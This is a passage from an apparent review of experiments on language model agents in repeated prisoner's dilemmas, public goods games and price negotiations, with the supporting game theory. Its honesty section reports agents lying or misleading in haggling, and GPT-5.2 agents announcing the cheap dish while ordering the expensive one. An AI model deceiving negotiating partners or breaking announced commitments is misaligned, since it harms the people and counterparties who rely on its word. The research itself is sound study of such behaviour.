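# Cooperative and competitive strategies of language model agents in repeated negotiation games

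## The games and what counts as cooperation in them

A language model agent is a language model that is given a role, a goal and a record of events, and that chooses an action or writes a message on each turn. Suppose one such agent sells coffee beans to another every Monday. The seller has information about the quality of that week's beans before the sale, but the buyer gets it only after paying. If the seller passes off a poor batch as a good one, it makes a sale it would otherwise have lost, but the buyer may have stopped relying on its claims by the following Monday.

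Since about 2023, researchers have tested language models in many games of this kind, partly because companies have begun to let such agents shop and negotiate for people. The researchers want to know whether the agents protect their standing with a partner or take the immediate gain, and why. A seller may describe its beans truthfully because it has weighed next week's sales against today's. Or it may simply reproduce a way of talking that it learned from human text, in which case it would probably stay truthful even if there were no later sales to protect, and might stop if someone reworded the task.

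The coffee case is an example of what *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a collection of economic games for language models, calls a persuasion game. The game runs for 20 rounds at a fixed price of 1. In each round, chance decides whether the product is good or bad. Only the seller sees the result, and it sends the buyer a message before the buyer decides whether to buy. The seller earns 1 from every sale. The buyer loses 1 on a bad product and gains, for example, 1 on a good product that is worth 2 to it. In a single round, a rational buyer would ignore the message, since the seller wants the sale whether the product is good or bad. Over 20 rounds, the buyer can check old messages against the products that arrived, so a record of honest messages becomes valuable to the seller.

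### How an experiment runs

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, used a simple loop that later work has borrowed. A program writes a prompt that gives the rules of the game, the points for each combination of choices and the history of play so far, then asks which option the model chooses. Each model gets such a prompt and answers without seeing the other's choice for that round. The program scores the two answers, adds the round to the history and sends the longer prompt. The game ends after ten rounds. The models do not change during the game, so any information an agent gains about its partner comes from the history in the prompt.

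Akata and colleagues labelled the two options F and J because loaded names could influence the choice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, drew a new pair of letters at random for each trial. The prompt in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), however, includes the game's name and labels the options "cooperate" and "defect", which makes it harder to tell whether the model is reasoning about the payoffs or recalling a famous puzzle.

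In bargaining games, the reply contains more than a letter. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) has agents write a private note and then a public message at each turn. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) has the model put its reasoning in a marked field, which the program removes before passing the rest to the other side. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) also separates binding offers from talk. In free conversation, a price might be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, and nobody can compute a gain from it without knowing which.

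One condition researchers can change is how the game ends. Affonso tells the models how many rounds they will play. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* compares games of 50 rounds with games that have a 5% chance of stopping after each turn. The latter last 20 turns on average, but the players cannot tell which turn will be the last. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a round it knows is final, but it may gain from cooperating if the game might continue.

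An agent may keep the same partner or meet new ones. In GLEE, the seller faces either one buyer throughout, who sees the whole history, or a series of new buyers, who see only how often earlier buyers bought and how often they got a bad product. Buyers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated marketplace, cannot recognise a seller by name, but they see a score, which is the share of favourable votes among the seller's last ten.

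The agents' instructions also matter, and they are easy to overlook when reading results. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, told their agents to be "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". If an agent bargains hard after such a prompt, we learn little about what it would do otherwise. Some studies therefore run the same game under several instructions. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), expert sellers serve customers who cannot judge the service. The sellers are given no particular attitude, a selfish one, or a concern for fairness or total welfare, and only the fairness and welfare instructions nearly eliminated cheating. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) likewise uses both selfish and cooperative instructions. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), merchant agents are told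 to seek the highest long-run sales and that sales depend on a star rating, but they have to discover from their own results that false claims lower the rating.

### The kinds of game

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest. Two players choose at the same moment either to cooperate, which costs oneself something and helps the other, or to defect, which favours oneself at the other's expense. Affonso's version pays these points:

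| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You 3, partner 3 | You 0, partner 5 |
| **You defect** | You 5, partner 0 | You 1, partner 1 |

In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated, which over ten rounds adds up to 10 points each instead of 30.

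A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each of five agents puts between 0 and 5 tokens into a shared pool. Suppose the pool is doubled and split equally among all five, whatever they gave. Each token in the pool then brings the group 2 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the giver. If everyone gives all 5 tokens, each ends with 10. If one agent keeps its 5 tokens while the other four give all of theirs, it ends with 13 and the others end with 8 each.

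In the trust game, a sender with, say, 10 points passes some or all of them to a receiver. The amount triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much, if any, to send back. If the sender passes on all 10 and the receiver returns half of the 30, both finish with 15.

In bargaining games, players make proposals instead of choosing from a fixed set of moves. In alternating-offer bargaining, they take turns proposing how to divide a sum, which loses value with each refusal. If the sum is 100 dollars and loses 10% per round, an even split gives each player 50 dollars in the first round and 40.50 in the third. In price haggling, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item, usually without knowing each other's limits. In Bianchi and colleagues' version, the item costs the seller 40, the buyer would pay up to 60, and they have at most ten turns.

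Real negotiations often cover several issues at once, and Davidson and colleagues use the example of a shared pizza to explain how this changes the game. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, every slice Alice gets is one Bob loses. If both like cheese, both benefit from more of it. If Alice is much hungrier than Bob, and Bob cares most about a thick crust, Bob can give up slices in exchange for a thicker crust and both are better off. An agent can get more than its opponent in such a game and still miss a trade that would have improved the result for both.

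### One negotiation in numbers

For example, a seller may refuse to go below 60 dollars because another customer would pay that much, while a buyer may refuse to go above 100 because a nearby shop sells the same item at that price. Each limit reflects the party's walk-away value, which is what it gets without a deal. The literature calls this the reservation value or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). At a price of 80, each party is 20 dollars better off than without the deal. At 65, the seller gains 5 and the buyer 35. The two gains always add up to 40 dollars, which is the surplus, the value the deal creates beyond what the parties would have without it.

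Deng and colleagues describe negotiation as a mix of a cooperative and a competitive game. Reaching a deal is the cooperative part, since 40 dollars of value are lost if the two sides fail to agree. Setting the price is the competitive part, since each dollar one side gains comes from the other. The two parts conflict, as in one of their sample conversations between two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The seller's minimum was 1,000 dollars and the buyer's maximum was 1,100. The seller opened at 2,000 and came down to 1,500. When the buyer offered 1,050, the seller noted privately that the offer was acceptable but still asked for 1,200, believing a higher price was possible. They eventually made a deal, but the seller had risked a joint gain of 100 dollars to increase its own share.

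Agents also make deals they should refuse. If our seller accepts 55, it is 5 dollars worse off than if it had walked away, while the buyer gains 45. Bergemann and colleagues count such deals separately because they would count as successes in an ordinary tally of agreements.

### What researchers measure

The cooperation rate is the share of an agent's choices that are cooperative. It works well for the prisoner's dilemma, and the equivalent in a public goods game is the share of tokens an agent gives. In haggling there is no cooperative move to count, so researchers measure the outcome instead. The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. The share of surplus is the fraction of the available gain that one side gets. If the seller will accept no less than 60 dollars and the buyer will pay no more than 100, the surplus is 40 dollars, and at price *p* the seller's share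 is (*p* − 60)/40 and the buyer's is (100 − *p*)/40. Joint surplus is the two sides' combined gain, often given as a percentage of the maximum possible, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

The joint surplus and how the parties divide it can change independently. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) doubled the retail price in a simulated supply chain, which tripled the margin that buyer and supplier had to divide. The agents found efficient deals about as well as before, but the buyer's average share rose from 39.9% to 52.7%.

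The deal rate is the measure most likely to mislead. Suppose two sellers with the same floor of 60 each face ten buyers with a ceiling of 100. The first accepts 65 every time and makes a total profit of 50 over its floor. The second holds out for 80 and loses one sale, so its deal rate is lower, but its total profit is 180.

| | Accepts 65 | Holds out for 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 100% | 90% |
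| Seller's share of surplus in each deal | 12.5% | 50% |
| Seller's total gain | 50 dollars | 180 dollars |
| Joint surplus | 400 dollars | 360 dollars |

The first seller looks more cooperative by deal rate, and it saved 40 dollars of joint surplus. But to do so it gave up 130 dollars of its own gain, all of which went to the buyers.

Something similar happens with actual models. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 language models haggle with a scripted counterpart whose limits were hidden from them. Where a deal was possible, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the time and kept 0.52 of the surplus in those deals. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and kept 0.70. Doubao's share is about an even split, so it would be harsh to call its result giving in. *TERMS-Bench* also tested a fixed rule that moves 30% of the remaining way towards its own limit with every offer.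 The rule closed 99.9% of the possible deals, matching the highest rate among the language models, and kept 0.39 of the surplus. It did so without taking any account of the partner or of future dealings.

### Conceding, cooperating and being honest

A concession and a cooperative move are easy to confuse because in both the agent gives up something to help its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating raises the combined payoff, because the agent gives up 2 points while a cooperating partner gains 3, or gives up 1 while a defecting partner gains 4. When a seller cuts its price by 10 dollars, the buyer gains only what the seller gives up. The cut creates value only if it saves a deal that would otherwise have failed, and it benefits the seller later only if the two sides meet again and the buyer returns the favour.

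Conceding does not reliably produce agreements. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the buyers that conceded most readily got the smallest share of the surplus and made the fewest deals.

Affonso argues that how often a model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is unrelated to how easy it is to negotiate with. In games between different models, the share that a model demanded for itself lay between 0.32 and 0.51 whatever its cooperation rate. This evidence is limited because the four Claude models with the highest cooperation rates, around 70%, played only against fixed strategies and so are missing from those games. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demand less than OpenAI's newest ones, which are the least cooperative, and this suggests some connection.

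One of the two main ways to measure honesty is to have another language model score the transcripts. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) used a judge that knew both sides' true limits and scored each agent from 0 to 4. An outright lie scores 0, a misleading but technically true statement 1, withholding information without lying 2, openness in pursuit of one's own interest 3, and help that goes against one's own interest 4. When neither side knew the other's limit, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 closed 97.5% of their deals and divided the surplus almost evenly, with 0.52 going to the buyer and 0.46 to the seller. Yet the seller's honesty score averaged only 0.96 and the buyer's 1.45, so a fair price doesn't show that the agents were truthful. The exact scores depend on the judge, since a second model drew the line between lying and misleading in a different place, but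 both judges rated Opus 4.7 the least honest of the five models tested.

In the games run by Shi and colleagues, each agent privately writes down what it intends to do, announces a move to the group, and then acts. The program compares the three, so no judge is needed. One game is the diner's dilemma, in which five agents split a restaurant bill evenly and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone does better if all order the cheap dish, but each is tempted by the expensive one because the others pay most of its price. A group of five GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements 96.7% of the time, and a group of five Llama-4-Maverick agents did so 98.4% of the time. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, earning 2.00 points each per round, while the Llama agents did the reverse and averaged 2.99. Counting broken promises would make the two groups look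 alike, although the Llama agents cooperated in nearly every round and the GPT agents in almost none.

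## When a good reputation pays: theory and predictions

A selfish player may still treat its partner well if it would lose more later by cheating than it would gain now. Game theorists worked out when this holds decades before anyone tested a language model. We can use their results to predict how an agent that cooperates for future gains should react when an experimenter changes the length of the game, the payoffs or the audience. An agent that cooperates for other reasons should react differently.

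### Cooperating when the game may go on

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating therefore means giving up 1 point so that the partner gains 2. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. At δ = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average.

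Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. A player that always cooperates gets 2 points in every round that takes place. The second round takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so the player can expect a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1−δ).

A player that defects now gets 3 points. From the next round on, its partner defects, and the best it can do is to defect as well for 1 point a round. It can expect

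3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1−δ).

Cooperating scores at least as much as defecting if 2/(1−δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For example, cooperating scores 10 points and defecting 7 at δ = 0.8, compared with 2.9 and 3.4 at δ = 0.3.

The threshold is the gain from one defection (3 − 2) divided by the difference between the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and the payoff when both defect (3 − 1), which gives 1/2. Affonso's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give the same threshold, since (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) is also 1/2. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the threshold, but raising only the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 3 to 3.5 increases it to 0.6.

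Grim trigger is harsher than necessary to deter defection. At δ = 0.8, a defector gains only 1 point by defecting and loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points over just three rounds of punishment. Shorter punishments are relevant because experimenters often limit an agent's memory. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, showed their models only the last three rounds.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. With the payoffs above, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is also worthwhile when δ is at least 1/2. But Rasmussen (2006) points out in *Reputation and Repeated Games* that its threat to retaliate isn't fully credible. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting. At δ = 0.8, the other player can expect 8.3 points if it retaliates, but 10 if it ignores the mistake. Grim trigger avoids this problem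 because once both players expect defection, each does best to defect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that the famous strategy tit-for-tat won both of Robert Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs, but came only fourteenth of fifty in a close repeat of them about twenty years later. Tit-for-tat almost certainly appears in language models' training text, so an agent that plays it may be reproducing it from that text.

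### The honest seller

The same arithmetic applies to honesty. Suppose a seller earns a profit of *v* in each round in which the buyer trusts it, and can gain *g* once by lying. The buyer discovers the lie before the next round and never trusts the seller again. The seller then loses δ*v* + δ²*v* + … = δ*v*/(1−δ), so honesty pays if

δ*v*/(1−δ) ≥ *g*.

With *v* = 2 and *g* = 5, honesty pays at δ = 0.8, where the seller would lose 8 to gain 5, but not at δ = 0.6, where the seller would lose only 3. The loss equals the gain at δ = 5/7, or about 0.71.

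Buyers do not catch every lie. If they catch a lie with probability *q*, the expected loss at δ = 0.8 falls from 8 to 8*q*, and honesty is the better strategy only if *q* is at least 0.625. If buyers catch only half of a seller's lies, the seller would do better to lie.

A firm can also profit from being trusted only if its price is above cost. Rasmussen describes a model by the economists Klein and Leffler in which a firm can make a good product at a cost of *c* or a worthless one for nothing, and customers who get a worthless one never return. The firm stays honest only if the price is at least (1 + *r*)*c*, where *r* is the rate at which it discounts later income. If a good product costs 10 to make and *r* is 25%, which corresponds to δ = 0.8, the price must be at least 12.50. At a price of 10, the firm would make no profit on good products, so it would lose nothing if its customers left.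 Competition that pushes prices down to cost therefore removes the incentive to be honest.

Rasmussen adds that economists use the word "reputation" in two senses. A firm may have a reputation for quality because it would lose customers by cheating, or because it has shown that it would not cheat even if there were no consequences. Customers get the same good product from both firms as long as cheating would drive them away. The coffee seller's two possible reasons for honesty are just as hard to tell apart while it has later sales to protect.

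### Dividing a sum

In alternating-offer bargaining, δ stands for the share of its value that the sum keeps after each refusal. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that two rational players who know each other's δ have only one division to settle on. Call the proposer's share *x*. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* of what is left, which is worth δ*x* today. The proposer therefore offers exactly δ*x* and keeps *x* = 1 − δ*x*, so

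*x* = 1/(1+δ).

At δ = 0.8, the proposer gets 55.6% of the sum and the responder gets 44.4%. If the players have different discount factors, the proposer gets (1−δ₂)/(1−δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's factor and δ₂ is the responder's. A proposer at 0.9 facing a responder at 0.8 gets 71% of the sum. If they swap factors, the proposer gets 36%.

An even split is therefore weak evidence of fairness. If 100 dollars lose 10% of their value with each refusal, a purely selfish proposer would keep 52.63 dollars, so an agent that offers half gives up less than 3 dollars. Experimenters learn more when the two sides lose value at different rates, because a selfish player and a fair one should then make very different offers.

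Players in Rubinstein's model have no reason to build a reputation, since they negotiate only once and have no private information. A seller that negotiates with the same buyer every month might refuse a decent offer today so that the buyer expects it to be tough next time. Whether that makes sense depends on how the series ends.

### What a known last round changes

In Rasmussen's version of a standard economics puzzle about a reputation for toughness, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and a different rival may enter each one. Fighting a rival with low prices costs the store more than sharing the market, but it seems worth fighting the first one to frighten off the other 19. In the last town, however, the store has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market, and the last rival knows this. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't frighten the last rival, and the same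 reasoning carries back to the first town, so the store never fights.

This reasoning from the last round to the first is called backward induction. In a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds, selfish players defect in round 10 because nothing follows it. They will do so whatever happened earlier, so neither can reward or punish the other's choice in round 9, and they defect there too. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Likewise, if the coffee seller and buyer both know that they will trade for exactly 20 weeks, a strictly rational buyer believes none of the seller's messages from the first week on, so a record of honest messages gains the seller nothing.

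Backward induction does not require players to know the exact length of the game. Rasmussen distinguishes a game that will stop at some unknown point before a fixed limit from one that has the same chance of stopping after every round. A fixed limit is enough to start the induction, however far away it is. With a constant chance of stopping, a player in round 100 can expect as many further rounds as it could in round 1. So it matters what the prompt tells the agents about when the game ends. Tewolde and colleagues told their models that another round would follow with a probability of 80%, so the agents had no last round to reason back from. In fact, they ran 15 rounds every time and weighted each round by the chance of reaching it.

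Backward induction also requires each player to be sure that the other is selfish and rational, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each must keep believing this even after a long run of cooperation, which a selfish and rational player should never have begun. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from shared knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible again. People tend to cooperate in long games with a known end until the last few rounds.

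### A small doubt about the partner

Suppose a player thinks that its partner plays grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. It can defect throughout, or it can cooperate until the last round and defect then, giving up early if the partner defects in round 1. Over ten rounds, it gets these points:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the last round | 21 | 9 |
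| Always defect | 12 | 10 |

Over ten rounds, trying cooperation loses 1 point if the partner is a defector and gains 9 if it is not. Over *N* rounds the possible gain is *N* − 1, so cooperation is worth trying if *p*(*N* − 1) ≥ 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the partner is not a defector. This simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/*N*, so a 10% chance is enough for ten rounds and a 1% chance for a hundred.

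In this example the partner's behaviour is fixed. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, treat the harder case of a partner that may be pretending. One player thinks the other is probably selfish and rational, but that there is a small chance it can only play tit-for-tat. If a selfish partner ever departs from tit-for-tat, it reveals that it is selfish, and by backward induction both players then defect to the end. The selfish partner therefore has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, since one early defection would lose it all the later cooperation. The first player, meanwhile, can reasonably risk one bad round for the chance of many good ones.

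Kreps and colleagues prove that there is an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects, and that it depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a doubt of 10%, players who avoid outcomes that are needlessly bad for both will not defect while more than 83 rounds remain. This rules out defection in the first 917 rounds of a 1,000-round game, but does not rule it out in any round of a ten-round game. Kreps and colleagues say the limit is loose, though, and that in one of their examples defection should appear only in the last round.

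The doubt need not be real. Suppose the first player knows that its partner is selfish, but the partner isn't sure that it knows. The partner then keeps pretending not to be selfish, and the first player pretends to believe it, because both earn more that way.

Whether players cooperate depends on the kind of doubt they have. Suppose one player might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, while everyone knows that the other is selfish. Both still defect in every round, because the selfish player is sure to defect in the last round, which leaves even a partner who enjoys mutual cooperation no reason to cooperate then. If both players have this doubt about each other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

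Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation argument on human players and found that it predicted their behaviour well. The argument also applies to language model agents. An agent that thinks one partner in ten might return its cooperation can cooperate for nine rounds out of ten purely out of self-interest. Early cooperation in a game with a known end is therefore not proof of goodwill or a sign that the agent failed to reason ahead.

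### Why defection can persist

A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If a partner always defects, cooperating earns 0 points instead of 1 and changes nothing in later rounds. So if both players always defect, neither gains by changing strategy alone, even at δ = 0.8. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Similarly, a firm gains nothing by making good products if customers expect worthless ones and stay away.

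Endlessly repeated games usually have many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that leaves each of them better off than permanent punishment would, including cooperation in half of the rounds or in a tenth of them. Rasmussen concludes that calling some behaviour an equilibrium of such a game means little, since nearly all behaviour is one.

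This limits what we can learn from a low cooperation rate. An agent that defects at δ = 0.8 may be ignoring the future, or it may be considering the future but expecting its partner to defect. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by using a scripted partner and telling the agent the script. The theory is more definite below δ = 1/2, where even grim trigger, the heaviest punishment available, can't make steady cooperation worthwhile. An agent that keeps cooperating there must have some reason other than its future points.

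### When messages carry information

Players can get stuck in a bad equilibrium, so they have good reason to talk. Messages are cheap talk if they bind nobody and sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when a listener should believe such messages, using the example of Sally, who is applying for a job and knows her own ability. If she would prefer a demanding job when she is able and an easy one when she is not, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing.

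When interests only partly agree, vague messages may be credible when exact ones are not. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a numerical example that fits our coffee seller. A batch has a quality of 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the seller would like the buyer's estimate to be 3/16 too high. If the buyer believed exact claims, a seller with a batch of quality 0 would claim 1/4, which is only 1/16 away from the estimate it wants, so exact claims are not credible. The seller could instead be limited to saying whether the batch belongs to the better two grades or the worse two. If most batches in the worse pair are of quality 1/4 and most in the better pair are of quality 3/4, a seller with a 1/4 batch will tell the truth, because lying would move the buyer's estimate further from the one it wants.

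In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 2 more points if its partner cooperates, whether or not the player does. A cooperator and a defector would therefore both promise to cooperate, so the promise carries no information. It also doesn't change the payoffs, which is why Tewolde and colleagues test devices such as contracts and mediators but not cheap talk. Talk is more useful in repeated games because players can agree on which of the many equilibria to follow and compare each other's promises with their moves.

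Even so, there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker says anything. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when the speakers share a language and have no reason to lie. They think people start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. A model trained on human text may have copied this habit.

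### Telling four kinds of player apart

An experimenter can't observe an agent's motives directly, but can change the game and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The agent might be one of four simple kinds of player. A strategic cooperator cooperates when the future gains are large enough. An unconditional cooperator cooperates even when there are no future gains. A short-sighted defector chooses whatever gives the highest payoff in the current round. A follower of surface patterns reacts to familiar wording or a familiar game and ignores the actual incentives.

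| Change to the game | Strategic cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | Short-sighted defector | Follower of surface patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The players know which round is the last | Defects in the last round, perhaps earlier | Cooperates to the end | Defects throughout | Does what it has learned to do in "the final round" |
| δ falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | Stops cooperating | Keeps cooperating | Defects at both values | Stays the same unless the new number is a cue |
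| The gain from one lie rises from 5 to 10, with *v* = 2 and δ = 0.8 | Starts lying | Stays honest | Lies at both values | Stays the same unless the new number is a cue |
| Partners can no longer see past conduct | Stops cooperating | Keeps cooperating | Defects either way | Changes only if words about being watched disappear |
| New story and labels, same payoffs | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | May change completely |

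These predictions hold only if the change in δ is large enough to affect whether cooperation pays. Tewolde and colleagues compared δ values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the models' behaviour hardly depended on δ. All three values are above the threshold of 1/2, so a strategic cooperator would have cooperated at each of them, and the result is not evidence that the models failed to think ahead. Comparing 0.8 with 0.3, which is below the threshold, would tell us more.

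Changes in who can observe whom are hard to interpret for another reason. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro choose how much to sell in a shared market, where all of them earn more if all hold back. The agents learned to hold back when they could see each other's choices, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents are not entirely rational, because the total is all an agent needs to work out its own payoff. But the total doesn't show which agent defected, so even a perfectly rational agent would have trouble identifying a defector to punish.

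Wording is not a perfect test either. When several equilibria are possible, a strategic player must guess which one its partner expects, and the story around the game may be a reasonable clue. An agent that cooperates more in a "community game" than in a "Wall Street game" might be following surface patterns, or it might be predicting that its partner will follow them.

An agent can defect in the last round without any foresight, although such defection looks like the best evidence of it. Textbooks explain at length that selfish players defect at the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a model could have memorised the rule "defect at the end" and apply it whenever a prompt mentions a final round. In the market game run by Yao and colleagues, a cooperating agent raised its sales from 3.75 units to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the last round. A strategic cooperator might do this, but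 an agent following the memorised rule could do much the same. In a related game, the researchers used the prompt to advise the agents to signal cooperation and to punish a partner that exploited them, so part of the strategy came from the instructions.

An experimenter could separate foresight from the memorised rule of defecting in the final round by keeping the words "final round" but adding that the same two players will start another ten rounds straight afterwards, with the record intact. A strategic cooperator should then keep cooperating to protect its reputation, while an agent that applies the rule will still defect. But an unconditional cooperator would also cooperate here, and only a game that really ends, or one with a very low δ, would distinguish it from a strategic cooperator. Experimenters therefore need to test the same model under several of these changes before they can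 say which kind of player it resembles.

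## Repeated two-choice games without conversation

In a prisoner's dilemma without messages, an agent can show goodwill only by giving up points, so the game is a simple test of whether agents protect a relationship or take the immediate gain. Results have depended heavily on which models researchers tested.

### Early results from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Akata and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got 0. One opponent was a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. Against it, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected in every later round. It was just as unforgiving when the researchers changed the labels, the cover story or the number of rounds.

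Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 unforgiving and selfish on this evidence, but the result can't distinguish a grudge from exploitation. The program never retaliated, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. With a partner that always cooperated, and with a copy of itself, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, including the last, where a selfish player would have defected. When the researchers described the program's plan in advance, GPT-4 defected in every round. When they mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started to cooperate again after a defection.

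*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found more forgiving play. GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 each played 100 rounds against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 forgave readily when the program defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with a program that never defected, but cooperated less than 30% of the time with any program that defected, even rarely.

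These programs ignored the model's moves, so cooperating could not make them cooperate later, and defecting would have scored more points in every round. The forgiving models lost points as a result, and Llama 3 came closest to the best strategy, which was to always defect. The experiment therefore shows how the models react to a partner's past moves, but not whether they would give up points to encourage later cooperation.

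Some of the forgiveness may also have come from trouble processing long prompts. With the full history in its prompt, Llama 2 gradually went back to cooperating with a program that always defected, and cooperated fully after round 50. When Fontana and colleagues showed it only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

### Twenty-five models in 2026

Newer models behave differently from these and from one another. In April 2026, Affonso published results from 51,906 trials in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Most games had neutral labels and an announced length of ten rounds. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated in 1.5% of rounds, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5%. The models differed much less in coordination games, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85.

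The cooperation rates are averages over ten games, although Affonso's main figure presents them as rates for the prisoner's dilemma. The games are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. Constant cooperation is not always the best joint plan in these games. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 7 points for defecting against a cooperator, so two players taking turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 points each per round, compared with 3 for constant cooperation.

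Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger models fit these trends less well. GPT-5.4's cooperation rate was 48.4%, close to GPT-4o Mini's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

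The published rates imply that a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects in about 94% of rounds instead of 50%. That is less than twice as often, although Affonso warns of a 33-fold increase. Cooperation would fall by a factor of eight, which is still a large change for a business partner to discover after an upgrade.

The comparison between small and large models is less reliable because they did not face the same partners. Sixteen mostly small models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. Claude Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because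 Opus's own cooperation kept strategies like tit-for-tat cooperating. Overall, Opus cooperated in 71.5% of rounds and Haiku in 39.8%. Based on how each model responded to cooperation and defection, these rates would have been about 49% and 37% if both had faced partners that cooperated half the time.

Affonso concludes that the best predictor of how much a model cooperates is its developer. Affonso also suggests that Anthropic's training method, which uses a written set of principles, gives its models more consistent habits. The evidence for this is correlational, as Affonso acknowledges. Developers also differ in their data, model sizes and much else, and the study did not vary the training while holding the rest fixed. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so the developer's name would poorly predict how much any one of them cooperates.

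### How models answer cooperation and defection

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated just after its partner cooperated and just after its partner defected. The table gives these rates for seven of the models, along with their cooperation in the last two rounds.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
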